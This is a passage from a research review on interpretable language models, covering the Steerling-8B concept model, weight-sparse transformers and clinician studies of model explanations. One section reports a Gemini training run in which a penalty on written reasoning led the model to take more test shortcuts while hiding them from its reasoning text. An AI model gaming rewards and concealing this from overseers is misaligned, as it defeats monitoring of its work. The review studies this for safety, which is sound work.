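Steerling-8B had a loss of 2.72, compared with the 2.61 that the team's formula had predicted from the small models, so it typically gave the correct token about 10% less probability than expected. The forecast was fairly good for such a large jump in size, and closer than the 2.25 predicted by a simpler formula. However, it shows only that the loss of concept models changes roughly predictably with size. To measure how much the layer raises the loss at this size, the team would have to train the same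 model on the same data without it.

The scaling experiment also doesn't measure all of the performance lost to transparency. The team chose a diffusion model largely because hidden tokens make better attributions possible. Comparing diffusion models with and without concepts can't show how much performance that choice sacrificed, and the losses of diffusion and next-token models are not directly comparable because the team estimated them differently.

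### Benchmarks

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, while six open models of about the same size averaged 57.8%. This difference is the basis for the claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers. All six used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B beat two older models, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, and trailed the other four by 8 to 16 points. One of those four, LLaDA 8B, is also a diffusion model and averaged 61.8%. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five peers averaged 45.4%.

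It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the concepts. Steerling-8B had less compute and, by its makers' account, too little mathematics and code in its main training data. They also hid too many tokens late in that run, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. A shorter second run repaired much of the damage. The benchmarks are good evidence that a model with a large concept layer can be useful, but they don't provide a measure of the loss of accuracy comparable to the AUC gaps in medicine.

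### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual

How much Steerling-8B's explanations reveal depends on how much of each score comes from concepts with names. The main measure of this, called concept contribution, is

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

Each term is part of the token's score. Steerling-8B averaged 0.876 before instruction training, but this measure counts unnamed concepts in full. In the invented "insulin" example, it comes to 0.875, although the named concepts supply only a fifth of the score. A model could average 0.876 even if its named concepts contributed nothing, so the figure sets no lower limit on how much of the score comes from concepts a person can read. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, so the unnamed ones could dominate.

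The measure can also be high when the residual decides the outcome. If the named concepts add 3, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, the concepts cancel out and the whole score comes from the residual, but the concept contribution is still 6/7, or about 0.86.

Removing the residual would have raised the concept contribution to exactly 1. The team kept it because removing it reduced capability too much in a trial with smaller models. That trial is some of the paper's most direct evidence of how much transparency reduces capability, and it suggests that the loss stays small partly because the model can bypass the constraint through the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky network similarly used unnamed units to help identify birds.

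The concept-detection loss of 0.002 does not by itself show that the model detects concepts well. It is an average over 33,732 concepts, of which the labelling model assigned only about eight to each passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts become easier to understand with scale, and all four of their measures did improve with compute in the small models. The forecasts for the full-sized model, Steerling-8B, were less consistent. On one measure, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, a formula based on compute alone predicted 2.16. The actual value was 1.55, which they present as better than expected. But a formula that used model size and data separately, and had fitted the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. Instruction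 training then raised the actual overlap to 2.86.

Changing a concept is a more practical test. The sum predicts exactly how a change in the concept layer will affect the next token's score, but users care about its effect on the text. After the main training run, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's numbers to its internal state at several layers. Steering failed for about a third of the concepts, at every strength tried. They then trained the model specifically to respond to steering, which raised its score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence with writing quality. Before that extra training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

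### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's constraint applies to the opaque part of the network, which Steerling-8B leaves unconstrained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each unit therefore has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one idea over many units.

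The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string in code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on that circuit's task dropped severely.

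One model's circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention step later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Researchers wrote these descriptions after training, as in post-hoc work, but the descriptions are of the network's own weights rather than a stand-in model.

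Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text instead of counting them, so two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network running. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The explanation correctly predicted a surprising mistake on new inputs, which is a harder test than most of the attributions in earlier experiments passed.

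However, the researchers examined only three circuits closely, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The units in the bracket circuit, together with some supporting units left out of the short description, have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced the circuit without knowing the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the surviving weights individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

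For a fixed number of parameters, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but it takes more compute. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this, since many units currently stop working during training. But Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

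The more realistic use of transparent models may be to help explain ordinary models after training. In an early experiment, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple translations between their internal states. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translating that change into the ordinary model made it much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

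### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers could try to make this text more honest by rewarding good reasoning and penalising bad reasoning, but such training may change only the text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

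*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Language about shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. This was one small run, and not part of any released model.

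Written reasoning can change in this way because the model can take a shortcut without writing about it. A constraint on the computation itself is harder to evade. For example, a weight of zero carries no signal, whatever the model writes. In Steerling-8B, removing a concept's term from the sum changes the token's score by exactly the value of that term.

Some of Steerling-8B's training rewards the appearance of an explanation. Training the model to shrink the residual can move information into unnamed concepts, which raises the concept contribution without giving a reader any new information. The team also scores how well the tokens each concept promotes match the concept's name. Later training for steering rewards nearly the same property, since it rewards the model for producing a concept's typical words when someone adds that concept, although the team says training does not directly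 reward what the score measures. The score rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 out of 5, so there is little sign so far that training has inflated it. A stronger test would use a measure that training never targeted, such as whether people who see only the named concepts can predict what the model will write.

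## Studies of people using transparent and explained models

Rudin's last premise is that people need faithful explanations to decide well. Researchers who test it measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much confidence people say they have in a model. Agreement is how closely their answers match its predictions. Error detection is whether they reject a prediction when it is wrong. Decision accuracy is how often their final decision is right, and it is the outcome that matters to patients. A doctor who copies every prediction of a model that is right for 80 patients in 100 agrees with it perfectly, catches none of its errors and is right 80% of the time. An explanation that only made this doctor trust the model more would leave that accuracy unchanged.

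The experiments so far give the premise little support. People can predict a small, readable model's output better than a black box's, but they have not made better decisions with it. Heatmaps have slightly improved clinicians' accuracy when the model was sound, but have done little to protect them from a biased model's errors.

### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences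 in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants estimated the prices of 12 new ones. Before giving each estimate, those with a model guessed its prediction and then saw it. People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the prediction. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups', going by the reported test statistic.

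However, people with the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it may have missed a smaller one. People with the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

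To test error detection, the researchers used apartments that the model overpriced. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which had 750 participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. The three-bathroom apartment was invented and had no true price, but for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the estimates of people who saw the formula were also further from the sale price.

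A likely reason is that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned that there was a model, and those who later saw the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, 800 people gave no initial estimates, and those who saw the formula again corrected mistakes less well. The difference was no longer significant when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

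Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model put too high a value on extra bathrooms. Doctors found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model in a similar way, by studying the model before anyone used it. The participants also had the apartment formula in front of them, but they were busy pricing one apartment after another. This suggests that a readable model is more useful to someone checking it in advance than to someone using it case by case. Doctors might do better than these participants because they know the subject, but they are also often short of time.

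### Clinicians and heatmaps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see heatmaps.

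The main outcome was the accuracy of the clinicians' own diagnoses, which was 73.0% without help. The changes from that level, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model, three for each patient, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one more mistake per clinician. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

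Unfaithful heatmaps do not explain this result. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, with heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice the problem. An explanation can therefore point to a fault without helping clinicians. This is a problem for Rudin's premise as well as for heatmaps, although clinicians might have found it easier to question a scorecard that gave points for being over 80 than a heatmap that highlighted bone.

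The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval excludes a full recovery, but the heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss or none of it.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the heatmap always came last.

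Senoner and colleagues found a larger benefit. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, report that radiologists in that study identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the black box alone. The radiologists were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

Senoner's radiologists caught more errors with heatmaps, but there is no clear evidence that Jabbour's clinicians did. The difference between the tasks may explain this. When a model reports a lung lesion, the heatmap shows the radiologist where to check for one. When a model reports pneumonia in an 80-year-old and the heatmap highlights bone, the clinician has to work out why the model would respond to it, and most of Jabbour's participants did not read X-rays for a living.

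### Trust and agreement

Many clinical studies measure whether explanations please or persuade clinicians, which is easier than measuring whether they improve decisions. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a neural network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The participants saw three post-hoc explanations for each of five patients. One was an attribution from integrated gradients. Another, a counterfactual, showed which changes in the patient's measurements would have lowered the predicted risk below a threshold. The third gave a rule, such as minimum values for heart rate and lactate, that was enough to keep the prediction high.

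All three increased the trust and understanding that clinicians reported, and attributions increased them most. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise attributions. But the model rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so participants saw no false alarms. The study therefore didn't test whether clinicians would withdraw the extra trust when a prediction was wrong, as they should. Hatherley and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which people reported similar levels of trust in response to real explanations and to placebo explanations that contained no information about the recommendation.

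Brown and colleagues also measured influence by asking clinicians to rank the five most important features before and after each explanation. Attributions again changed clinicians' thinking most. However, they listed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for the other two types of explanation, which may account for some of the difference.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) found that adding an explanation did not significantly increase how closely participants followed the model's suggested prescription. Several participants commented that the variables in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. If their doubts were justified, low agreement was a good result, so agreement can't be interpreted without knowing whether the advice was correct. The paper also cites a study of a psychiatric prescribing tool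 in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations.

A study of accuracy can instead measure agreement with the AI's advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that persuaded participants to accept it would have raised their accuracy. The same explanations might have lowered accuracy if some of the advice had been wrong.

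### The case for a less accurate model

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reject the claim that choosing an interpretable model over a more accurate one is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that patients' care depends on the decisions doctors make with the model, and that doctors may make better use of a model they can understand.

One reason doctors might leave an accurate black box unused is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Research has found it most often among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. Patients gain nothing from the accuracy of a model their doctors don't use, so developers would have a reason to build readable models even if doctors' preference for them were a prejudice. Accuracy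 also matters less for some tools than for others. One pathologist in a study said that software for marking suspicious areas did not have to be very accurate, because the pathologist would examine those areas anyway.

A simple formula shows what the argument requires. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of its correct predictions that the doctor follows, and $c$ the share of its wrong predictions that the doctor corrects. Then

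$$\text{accuracy of the final decision} = a f + (1-a)\,c$$

Suppose a black-box model is right for 90% of patients, and doctors follow 95% of its correct predictions and correct 20% of its wrong ones. Their decisions are right 87.5% of the time. If a readable model is right for only 87% of patients, doctors could do as well by still following 95% of its correct predictions and correcting about 37% of its errors, or by still correcting 20% of its errors and following nearly 98% of its correct predictions. A small change in how often doctors accept good advice can matter as much as a large change in how many errors they catch, because most predictions are correct.

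There is reasonable evidence that an accurate model does not guarantee better decisions. *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies of clinicians who used diagnostic software. Half of the 107 results tested for significance showed an improvement. In the six studies that resembled normal clinical practice, 16 of 20 results showed no difference. But the typical study had only four clinicians, so many of the studies could have missed a moderate benefit.

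The evidence that readability closes this gap is much weaker. In the apartment experiments, showing people the two-feature formula did not significantly increase how closely they followed good predictions, and it usually made them worse at correcting bad ones. Those participants were not doctors, and experts may be more averse to black boxes. The review by Vasey and colleagues also compared software that gave only an answer with software that gave some information about its process, but this produced no additional findings.

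Judging models by the final decision also weakens the case for requiring faithful explanations. If a heatmap makes radiologists 4.7 points more accurate, it meets this standard whether or not it shows how the network works. Hatherley, who co-wrote both papers, defends post-hoc explanations partly on these grounds in the 2026 paper. The two positions are compatible, but together they imply that the choice between a readable model and an explained black box should depend on experiments on doctors' decisions. An unfaithful explanation may help doctors with the patients in the experiment but mislead them about different patients, as the tests of attributions suggest it could.

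### The case for validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that post-hoc explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging a single prediction. Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise their reasoning in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). A doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense and has to rely on intuition, which the explanation does not justify. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor sees a kidney, but the network may be responding to something else in the same place, in which case the explanation gives false reassurance. Ghassemi and colleagues favour rigorous validation instead, including tests on data from other hospitals.

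Cinà and colleagues accept this for images but not for patient records, where each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation lists body mass index and glucose, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons, and may distrust the prediction if the model treated a worrying test result as harmless. The distinction is fair, but a doctor who knows what "glucose" means still does not know whether the attribution is faithful. With a short risk score or a small additive model, the doctor would know both what the inputs mean and how they produced the prediction.

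They also argue that developers can use both validation and explanation. Every model needs thorough testing, and explanations could help developers discard implausible models before starting an expensive trial. The asthma rule supports this argument, because validation on past records would not have caught it, and a trial in which the model influenced treatment might have harmed patients before revealing it. Validation would have worked better than heatmaps on Jabbour's biased model, but only if somebody had thought to compare its accuracy for patients above and below 80.

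Software designers may be able to reduce false reassurance by having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the prediction. In the third apartment experiment, people who gave their own estimate first were not misled by the visible formula. Vasey and colleagues similarly found that software was more often associated with improvement when it showed its answer after the doctor had made a first judgement. Neither finding isolates the effect of the order, because the studies also differed in other ways. Still, the change is easy to make and works with any kind of model.

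None of these clinical studies compared doctors who had a transparent model with doctors who had an explained black box. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to compare all the options on the same patients, randomly giving clinicians a black box alone, the same black box with explanations, or a transparent model. The trial should include a realistic share of wrong predictions. If explanations did not help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones, that would support Ghassemi and colleagues' view. If Hatherley and colleagues' 2023 argument is right, clinicians with a less accurate transparent model would, in at least some settings, make better decisions than those with the black box. Testing their claim about health would also require following the patients afterwards.

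The trial should include a group that sees scrambled explanations, because if those helped as much as real ones, the benefit would not come from the explanations' content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used this kind of control in ten cases, shuffling the contributions among the features without telling the physicians.

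Such a trial would have to be large. If clinicians are right about 80% of the time, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes roughly 6,400 decisions per group by the standard formula. The number is higher once the calculation accounts for each clinician making several decisions. Jabbour and colleagues' study, with 457 clinicians, had at most about 2,000 decisions per group for each kind of model.
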